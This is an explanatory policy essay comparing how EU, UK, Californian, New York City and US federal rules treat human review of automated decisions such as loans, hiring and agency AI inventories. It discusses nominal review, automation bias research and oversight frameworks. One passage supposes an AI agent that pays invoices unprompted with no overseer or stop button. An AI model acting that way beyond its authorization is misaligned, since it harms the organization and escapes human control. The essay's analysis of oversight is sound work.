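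### One refused loan, three kinds of review

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a van loan, and the lender's software recommends a refusal. In one version of this case, the software sends the refusal itself. In a second, a loan officer confirms it, as the officer has confirmed every refusal the software has recommended so far. In a third, the officer reverses one in ten of the recommended refusals.

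| Law | Software alone | Officer confirms every refusal | Officer reverses one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 | Applies. The lender needs an exception | Probably applies, unless the lender can show real review | Probably doesn't apply to refusals the officer reviewed properly |
| Britain: 2025 Act | Applies. Allowed with safeguards | Same test of real review | Same |
| California: automated decision rules | Apply from January 2027 | Apply if the officer fails any part of the test | Probably don't apply if the officer passes it |
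| US: federal lending law | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The middle column is uncertain because an officer who always agrees with the software isn't necessarily careless. The software may refuse only hopeless applications. If a conscientious officer would reverse 1% of refusals, there is still a 37% chance that 100 in a row would contain none to reverse (0.99 to the power of 100), so a regulator can learn little from a short record. Over 1,000 refusals the chance drops to about 1 in 23,000, and the lender would need a good explanation for the lack of reversals.

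The officer in the last column isn't automatically safe either, because these laws apply to each decision and a reversal rate is an average. The officer might study 200 of 1,000 refusals, reverse half of those and click through the other 800. The reversal rate would still be one in ten, but 800 applicants, possibly including the plumber, would have had no real review.

The result in the EU can also depend on who built the software. If the software relies on an outside agency's score, and the officer follows that score nine times in ten, the agency may be making an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. Nine in ten is close to "almost all", but a court could reasonably decide either way. British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

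The plumber example uses a business loan because California's new rules don't cover most household lending. The state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law covers. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to both business and household loans. It bans discrimination and entitles refused applicants to the main reasons for the refusal, whether software or a loan officer made the decision.

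### The incentive to add a reviewer

In all three places, the lender has fewer duties if the officer's involvement is enough to count. It can skip the notices, opt-outs and special appeals, and in the EU it does not need an exception. National Law Review describes sufficient human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities" in California.

A loan officer who spends 15 minutes on each refusal takes 30 times as long as one who spends 30 seconds, so real involvement costs the lender much more. The lender's records show both officers as having reviewed the file, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart. Nominal human review is therefore the cheapest way for the lender to seem compliant.

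A cursory human review can leave applicants worse off than full automation would. If the software alone refuses the plumber in London, he or she can demand that a person look at the case. But if a hurried officer has clicked "confirm", the lender can say that a person already has. To dispute that, the plumber would need evidence of how long the officer spent on the file and what was on the screen.

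LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes two roles for human review under data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard that organizations must provide. The report says review should be more than a "token gesture", but organizations have an incentive under the first role to include a reviewer, even one who achieves little.

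Companies have reasons besides these laws to keep people involved in decisions. Lenders keep officers partly because wrongly refusing applicants loses them good customers, and some companies in the IMA India interviews kept people in charge for reasons that had little to do with regulation. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies add reviewers mainly to escape these laws.

### Do reviewers correct algorithms?

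Human review may fail even when a company wants it to work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and vendors that chose them to the staff who operate them.

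Later experiments mostly support the first part of this argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. Discrimination is often hard for a reviewer to detect because it shows up only as a pattern across many cases, and the reviewer sees one file at a time.

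In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no job at stake, so experienced recruiters might resist the recommendations more, although the professionals in the European study didn't do noticeably better.

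Good counterevidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's risk tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

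Unlike many reviewers, the hotline staff heard the caller, could look up the family's records and had real discretion to disagree. A loan officer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button has no independent way to notice a mistake. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found results consistent with this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

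Green's argument seems stronger against routine sign-off than against review on request. In most of these experiments, reviewers got no new information from the person affected. But an applicant who contests a refusal can tell the reviewer something the software didn't have, such as that the lender has confused them with someone else or that a debt on the file was paid years ago. Review on request helps only people who know about the decision and have time to challenge it, so it can't replace testing the software.

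### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

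On paper the law reaches beyond full automation, because it covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision as well as those that replace one. The city's rules then narrowed this. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law, even if candidates with low scores rarely get an interview in practice. (Someone could argue that the score overrules everything else in that case, but the employer makes the first judgment about this.)

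For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools, some may have decided their tools weren't covered, and others may have hidden the documents well. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

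In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforced its law on automated employment decision tools from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints about these tools. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% didn't reach the right agency.

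A system that relies on complaints was unlikely to work here, because a rejected candidate who never received a notice doesn't know that software scored the application and so has no obvious reason to complain. On Fabric's scale, every covered tool would still count as regulated.

### How to test for meaningful review

One response to nominal review is to define real review more carefully, as California has. Its three-part test covers what the reviewer knows, does and has the authority to decide, so an officer who can't interpret the score or never opens the file fails it. This makes the test better than a bare requirement for human involvement, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

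The reversal rate alone is a poor measure of how well officers review the software's decisions. Suppose 100 of the software's 1,000 refusals are wrong. An ideal officer would reverse those 100. An officer who reversed 100 at random would correct only about 10 of the wrong refusals, leaving about 90 applicants wrongly refused, and would approve about 90 who should have been turned down. Both officers would have a reversal rate of 10%. If regulators set a minimum rate, lenders could therefore meet it without making better decisions overall.

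A lender could run a better test by inserting 50 files with known errors, such as another person's debt or an income missing a digit, and counting how many the officer catches. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The errors have to be factual, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Reviewers may also become more careful once they know some files are tests. None of the three laws requires this test.

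Green's alternative is to require evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all and show that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would then have a say. This would stop an agency from assuming that appointing a reviewer solves the problem. However, the process would be slow, and a private lender has no obvious equivalent of public approval.

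Lawmakers could also make fewer duties depend on whether a person reviews the decision. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems even where a person makes the final decision. California's earlier drafts would have gone further in this direction than its final rules, but they would also have covered many tools that only inform a person's judgment. Giving reasons and correcting factual errors seem easy enough to require in every case. US lenders already have to give reasons, and they can't avoid that duty by adding an officer who only clicks "confirm".

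## The EU AI Act: duties set by purpose

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems by what they are for, so a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a recruiter reads every application or none. Under data protection law, a lender can avoid some duties by having a loan officer take a real part in each decision, but the AI Act mostly doesn't allow this.

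The Act's definition of AI covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The reference to autonomy helps determine whether software counts as AI, but none of the Act's tiers starts at a particular level of autonomy.

### Four tiers

The Act has four tiers:

- Prohibited practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters.
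- High-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements before sale and during use.
- Systems with transparency duties. A company must design its chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, for example.
- Everything else, for which the Act requires very little.

The same software can fall into different tiers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that emotion recognition is banned in workplaces and schools but high-risk elsewhere. It is also high-risk, rather than banned, when an employer uses it for medical or safety reasons.

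A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside testing under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The list covers specific uses, and the European Commission expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside it. For instance, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. A self-employed plumber who wants a van loan is a borderline case, because a sole trader counts as a person but the draft guidelines exclude scoring systems that use only business data. The classification is the same whether or not a loan officer confirms the refusal.

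The Act therefore only loosely fits the domain explanation for Fabric's results, because it can set very different duties for two tools in the same personnel department.

### Four ways out of the high-risk tier

Article 6(3) exempts a listed use that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one:

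- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- (b) It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- (c) It detects patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. A tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
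- (d) It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions an official needs for a benefits case.

None of these exemptions apply to a system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could meet condition (c), but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The four conditions make something close to autonomy relevant again, because they depend on how far the system shapes a decision. But adding a human reviewer isn't enough to meet any of them. The European Commission says a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, cannot take the system out of the high-risk tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The reviewer's role can only help to show that the system's own task is minor.

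This seems a better test than whether a person was meaningfully involved, because a regulator can check what software does more easily than how carefully someone reviewed its output. The drawback is that an employer's careful review does not affect how its tool is classified.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. A provider that claims one must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

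### Two hiring tools

Suppose a company sells one tool that reformats CVs for a searchable database and another that ranks applicants and picks the top five. Both use a language model, so both are AI systems under the Act (a script that follows fixed rules might not be). Both are also intended for recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The reformatting tool is exempt from the high-risk requirements because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't evaluate anyone. The European Commission describes the task in a similar example the same way, but cites condition (d) instead of (a), presumably by mistake. The company must still document its assessment and register the tool.

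The ranking tool meets none of the conditions for an exemption. Judging applicants is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and no person has yet assessed them, so the tool has no human assessment to improve or compare with earlier ones. It also profiles applicants, which would rule out an exemption anyway. Recruiters may override the ranking, but it is still a main input to their decision.

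Small changes can end the reformatting tool's exemption. If it labelled some CVs "less useful", those labels would be judgments that affect the outcome. If the company connected it to the ranking tool, regulators would assess the two as one system. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that only "genuinely separable" parts that don't contribute to the high-risk purpose can stay exempt.

Even the exempt version could keep someone from getting a job. If it records eight years of experience as eight months, a recruiter who searches for applicants with at least five years won't see that CV. The draft guidelines allow exempt systems to carry some risk and don't require a separate assessment of how much.

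The Commission's other employment examples show how weakly these tiers follow autonomy:

| Tool | What a person does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sends emails acknowledging applications | Nothing | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Gives available times | Exempt |
| Checks professional licences against official registers | Follows up problems | Exempt |
| Ranks applicants | Can override the ranking | High-risk |
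| Gives applicants a background risk score | Formally reviews the file | High-risk |
| Suspends tutors who have low ratings | Nothing before the suspension | High-risk |

In Fabric's terms, the email tool is autonomous, while a person controls the result of the ranking tool. The ranking tool is high-risk, but the email tool is not, because a mistake in an acknowledgement email rarely matters. The tutor tool is both autonomous and high-risk.

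### Duties for providers and deployers

Autonomy does affect what happens once a system is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the level of autonomy. The tutor tool should therefore need stronger measures than the ranking tool, but the Article doesn't specify how much stronger. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

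- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for some police, border and asylum uses.

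Article 26 covers deployers, such as an employer that buys the ranking tool. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the employer must suspend use and inform the provider. It must also tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants that it is using AI to help make decisions about them.

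A deployer can undermine a provider's good design. A vendor may build a clear "reject this ranking" button, but an employer may then give one recruiter 400 applications to check in an afternoon. Article 26 requires the employer to support that recruiter but sets no minimum time per application. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the employer to measure how many of the tool's mistakes the recruiter catches.

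### What the lowest tier leaves to choice

For AI outside the upper tiers, the Act relies mainly on voluntary codes of conduct, which EU and national authorities are supposed to encourage. A company can apply some of the high-risk requirements, write its own policy, or leave the matter to its developers. Lawmakers therefore intended informal practice in this tier. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

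Fabric has two uses that are overseen by nothing stricter than ad-hoc practice, and the Act would probably treat them differently. The writing assistant would carry few duties. The tool that gives students feedback on quizzes could well be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating learning outcomes. In that case, its developer's own choice of safety checks would not be enough.

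A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must record its reasons, but a provider in the lowest tier, whose product isn't on the list, doesn't have to record anything. An outsider therefore can't tell whether that provider judged the risks small or never considered them.

### Later deadlines and lighter duties

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR. Duties for uses on the list moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

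Systems already on the market before the deadline can stay exempt for longer. If the company sells its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives vendors a reason to release early and avoid major redesigns.

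The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which covers providers and deployers in every tier. They previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The final law still requires providers to register systems that use the Article 6(3) exemptions, but no longer requires a short summary of why the system is exempt. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for these systems, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that negotiators restored it in May. The entry will still name the condition that the provider relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the exemption will have less information.

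The Commission's guidelines are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

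### Agents without a fixed purpose

The Act classifies an AI system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The ranking tool has only one use, but an AI agent with a browser and access to company files might both book flights and shortlist applicants. Its provider has to classify it before it is used for either task.

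Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that this effectively presumes broadly marketed AI is high-risk and "may set a high bar", since many providers mention recruitment or public sector decisions in their marketing.

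The objection is weak for a provider that advertises its agent to recruiters, but stronger for one that sells a general assistant. That provider must either bring the whole product up to the high-risk standard for a use that few customers may want, or publish exclusions that some customers will ignore. A customer that changes the assistant's purpose to a listed one can take on the provider's duties. For example, a bakery that uses a general assistant to rank 30 applicants could, in principle, become responsible for the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system.

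The tiers can also miss serious harm. Paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list, so an agent that pays invoices unprompted would need no overseer or stop button under Article 14, however much money it could move. The danger comes from its access to a bank account, which may not be clear from its stated purpose.

Defenders of the Act point to the European Commission's position that linked agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking of applicants into five harmless-looking steps. They also note that the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. When adding uses, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. The Act also sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the most capable models must be assessed for systemic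 risk.

These replies deal well with attempts to avoid the rules but do little about the invoice agent. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and duties on a model's maker don't limit the bank access that a customer gives an agent built on that model. Tiers based on autonomy alone would also be flawed, since they would cover the tool that sends acknowledgement emails and miss the one that ranks applicants.

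The Omnibus's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent offers a possible alternative to setting duties by purpose. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable result. A similar rule for agents could be based on what they can do and what they can access. So far, the Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that test AI products.

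### What effective oversight would take

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't explain how to organize their work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for this. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and divide it into three layers:

- Real-time oversight: someone corrects or stops individual outputs.
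- Systemic oversight: someone monitors results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned.
- Compliance oversight: someone checks that the use follows laws and contracts, and can demand changes.

Overseers in each layer need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is practical in the time available.

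The researchers turned this into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English and can lower their scores.

A hiring manager gets warnings about poor audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for differences between groups and can switch the scoring off, while a compliance officer decides whether those differences are unfair. Filling in the template revealed a risk that the division of responsibility between two overseers would be unclear.

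The hiring manager couldn't do all this alone. If 400 applicants each record 15 minutes of video, watching everything takes 100 hours, and the employer presumably bought the software to avoid that. If the manager watches only the 10% of applicants with warnings, the work takes 10 hours, but any bias in the other 360 applicants' scores will go unnoticed unless the technician finds it.

In air traffic control, a stop button may not be enough. Aircraft can't pause in mid-air, so if a controller switches off a system that predicts flight paths, someone still has to predict them. Gaube and colleagues warn that people lose skills they stop practising. An air traffic service that relies on controllers to take over would therefore have to keep them trained and have enough of them on duty.

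A radiologist can override each result from the diagnostic system, which looks for bleeding on head scans. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns of mistakes, and a committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients. In the Israeli hospitals Raz studied, individual physicians could adjust the alert threshold. A safety officer could check whether such changes caused the tool to miss more bleeds.

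Having a person approve each dose change is impractical for automated insulin delivery, because the pump may adjust the dose while its wearer is asleep. Safety therefore has to depend more on dose limits, alarms and testing before use.

The four cases show that the template can describe oversight in quite different settings and expose gaps in that oversight. Members of the research team filled in the templates themselves and did not measure results, so the cases don't show whether the template reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact. Developers may need to build guardrails into those systems before deployment, so that less depends on a person noticing a mistake in time.

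## AI uses across the US federal government

The EU's tiers depend on an AI system's purpose, regardless of who makes the final decision, while US federal agencies must also consider how much a decision relies on the AI. The agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses, which had 3,611 entries for 2025, compared with Fabric's 20. They don't have to report how autonomous their systems are, so even with this many entries, it is hard to check whether the most autonomous uses get the strictest oversight.

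President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Agencies must update them at least once a year and include uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most research.

### What makes a use high-impact

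The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set out the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. OMB reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, jobs, credit or government services.

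OMB states that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. A human reviewer can therefore affect whether a use counts as high-impact, provided that the decision rests on the reviewer's own work.

OMB presumes 15 types of AI use are high-impact when a decision rests on the AI. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must generally publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

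The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has applied this test to hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) advises agencies that AI résumé screening is generally not high-impact if an official checks the application itself and reaches their own conclusion. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

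Suppose a tool screens 600 applications and proposes rejecting 450. An official who spends five minutes on each proposed rejection needs 37.5 hours. One who spends 20 seconds on each needs 2.5 hours and is almost certainly relying on the tool. Only the slower official's agency could reasonably say that the tool isn't high-impact.

Kupor also wants the official to record their own conclusion, and treats a rationale that merely restates the AI's as a sign that the AI made the decision. Auditors can check this record, although a hurried official could reword the AI's rationale in a few seconds.

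### Seven safeguards and three ways around them

An agency with a high-impact use must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its benefits, data and effects on people's rights, have someone who didn't help develop it review the assessment, and get an official to sign for the remaining risk;
- monitor it for harm and declining performance;
- train the people who operate it;
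- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB doesn't require a person to approve every action, because waiting for approval is sometimes impractical. Its example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. An agency using such a mechanism must still work out who is accountable for it.

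Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and OMB told them to safely stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. They can avoid some or all of the requirements in three ways. An official can determine that a use isn't high-impact. The chief AI officer can certify a use as a pilot of limited scale and duration, so that the practices apply only where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

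In all three cases, the decision stays inside the agency and mostly needs approval from the agency's own staff. By contrast, a robotaxi company in California needs approval from two outside regulators before it can charge for driverless rides. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by an untested benefits tool would need to sue under another law. On Fabric's scale, the memorandum is closer to an organization policy for the whole executive branch than to regulation, even though Congress required OMB to issue it.

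### The 2025 inventory

OMB published the combined inventory of federal AI uses on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. It also reports that the total grew 105% in a year, but that figure is based on an early count for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%.

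In 2025, agencies marked 445 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, under the Biden administration's broader definition, they put 351 uses (16.5%) in the equivalent categories. The share fell partly because NASA started including research projects, which raised its count from 18 uses to 425, only one of which is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses, followed by NASA and the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most of the high-impact uses are at Veterans Affairs. Health and Human Services marked very few of its uses as high-impact, which is surprising for a department responsible for public health.

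A use's field also doesn't determine whether it is labeled high-impact. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that 27 of the FBI's 50 AI uses support law enforcement, and only nine of those are high-impact.

#### How many met the requirements

The closest thing to a government-wide count of compliance comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An outsider couldn't confirm that these uses followed the rules, though some may have, since an agency could have tested a system without recording it.

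Some agencies filled the gaps around the April deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had completed the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also moved four other uses out of deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, didn't post its update until July.

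Waivers seem to be rare. FedScoop describes one that lets Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a document search tool, although the Energy Department doesn't class the tool as high-impact.

The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* shows that, under the earlier rules, 206 of the 227 uses marked as affecting rights or safety got compliance extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 has no equivalent procedure, so an agency that isn't ready to comply has more reason to relabel a use or call it a pilot.

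### Three entries compared

Three entries from 2026 show that the inventory can contain little information about a person's role. The second column is partly inference, because agencies don't have to report it.

| Entry | Likely role of a person | High-impact? | Safeguards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate tool, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Officers act on what it finds | Yes | All "in progress", later deleted |
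| Records management system, Environmental Protection Agency | Unclear; it may sort some records by itself | Yes, later changed to no | None required after the change |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, US International Trade Commission | Staff edit its drafts | No; listed collectively | None |

The licence plate tool went into operation in September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that ICE moved it back to pilot status in July 2026 without explanation and removed all information about its safeguards from the inventory entry. Pilots are exempt only if they are small and temporary, and the revised entry does not show that this one is both.

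The Environmental Protection Agency gave its records system a lower label in April, shortly after the compliance deadline. That label is probably right if the system only files documents, but a mistake could matter much more if the system determines which records officials can find when someone requests them.

The third entry gives little more detail than a software list. In USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the trade commission confirms that it uses Copilot to transcribe meetings, sort email and draft documents, and estimates between 1 and 100 users for each task. Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed the same product as high-impact until the Energy Department changed the label in April. The change seems correct for ordinary office work, but a manager could also paste in two candidates' applications and follow Copilot's choice, and a list of products would not show that use.

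### What agencies don't have to report

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out 23 general fields for each use and another nine for deployed high-impact uses. The general fields include the problem the AI addresses, its outputs, its supplier and whether it uses personal data, but none covers whether a person must approve the output before it takes effect.

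A tool that sends out benefit denials and one that only advises a caseworker could therefore have the same answers in every multiple-choice field. The free-text description of outputs might reveal the difference, but only if the writer mentioned it.

The nine additional fields cover oversight more directly, including whether an agency has trained operators, set up a fail-safe and created an appeal process. M-25-21 also requires suitable human oversight, but on that practice OMB asks only about the fail-safe. An agency can answer every question without reporting how often a reviewer sees a case or overrules the AI.

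OMB's definition of AI excludes programs that follow only rules written by people, so some autonomous software doesn't appear. For example, a program that rejects every late application would be left out even if nobody checked its decisions. Fabric does include such programs.

Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively, as the trade commission did with Copilot. Most are office tasks, but the list includes managing security controls for computer systems, which can involve software that blocks a user or connection on its own. An agency must list such a use separately only if it considers the use high-impact.

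### What auditors found

Mistakes and omissions make the inventories even less reliable. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it analysed. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided weren't AI.

A more recent audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active uses in June 2025. Auditors found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or stage of development. One entry covered a tool built to select tax returns for research audits, but two other units had begun using it to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. The IRS argued that these were all one use because the goal was similar.

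That disagreement matters for oversight because an agency that lists all three uses in one entry can easily assess the risk only once and miss what changes when the tool helps decide which taxpayers face an enforcement audit.

The IRS had also left out of its inventory several AI tools that its criminal investigators use to gather online information for cases. Some officials didn't realize that the inventory covered tools from contractors or for law enforcement. Others worried about revealing sensitive methods, but the IRS could have listed the tools internally without publishing them. It had already withheld 65 of its 126 active uses from the public as too sensitive or exempt research.

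Staff cuts made these problems harder to fix. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because the team doing them had lost staff. It then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory of its AI uses for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. The agency's inspector general pointed out in September that the inventory left out a pilot with the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

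SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and seems to have the better argument, since fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of high-impact uses. The managers could still argue that investigators, rather than the model, would decide what to do about each loan. Agencies have to list pilots whether or not they are high-impact.

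### Do agencies have reason to choose the lower label?

Under M-25-21, an agency that labels an AI use high-impact must meet seven requirements or stop the use. To avoid the label for a use on the memo's high-impact list, the agency must write an explanation and publish a summary. This could still save a lot of work for an agency that has lost staff, and the memo doesn't require anyone outside the agency to approve the explanation.

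The inventory contains some evidence of this. It lists 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies have decided are not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

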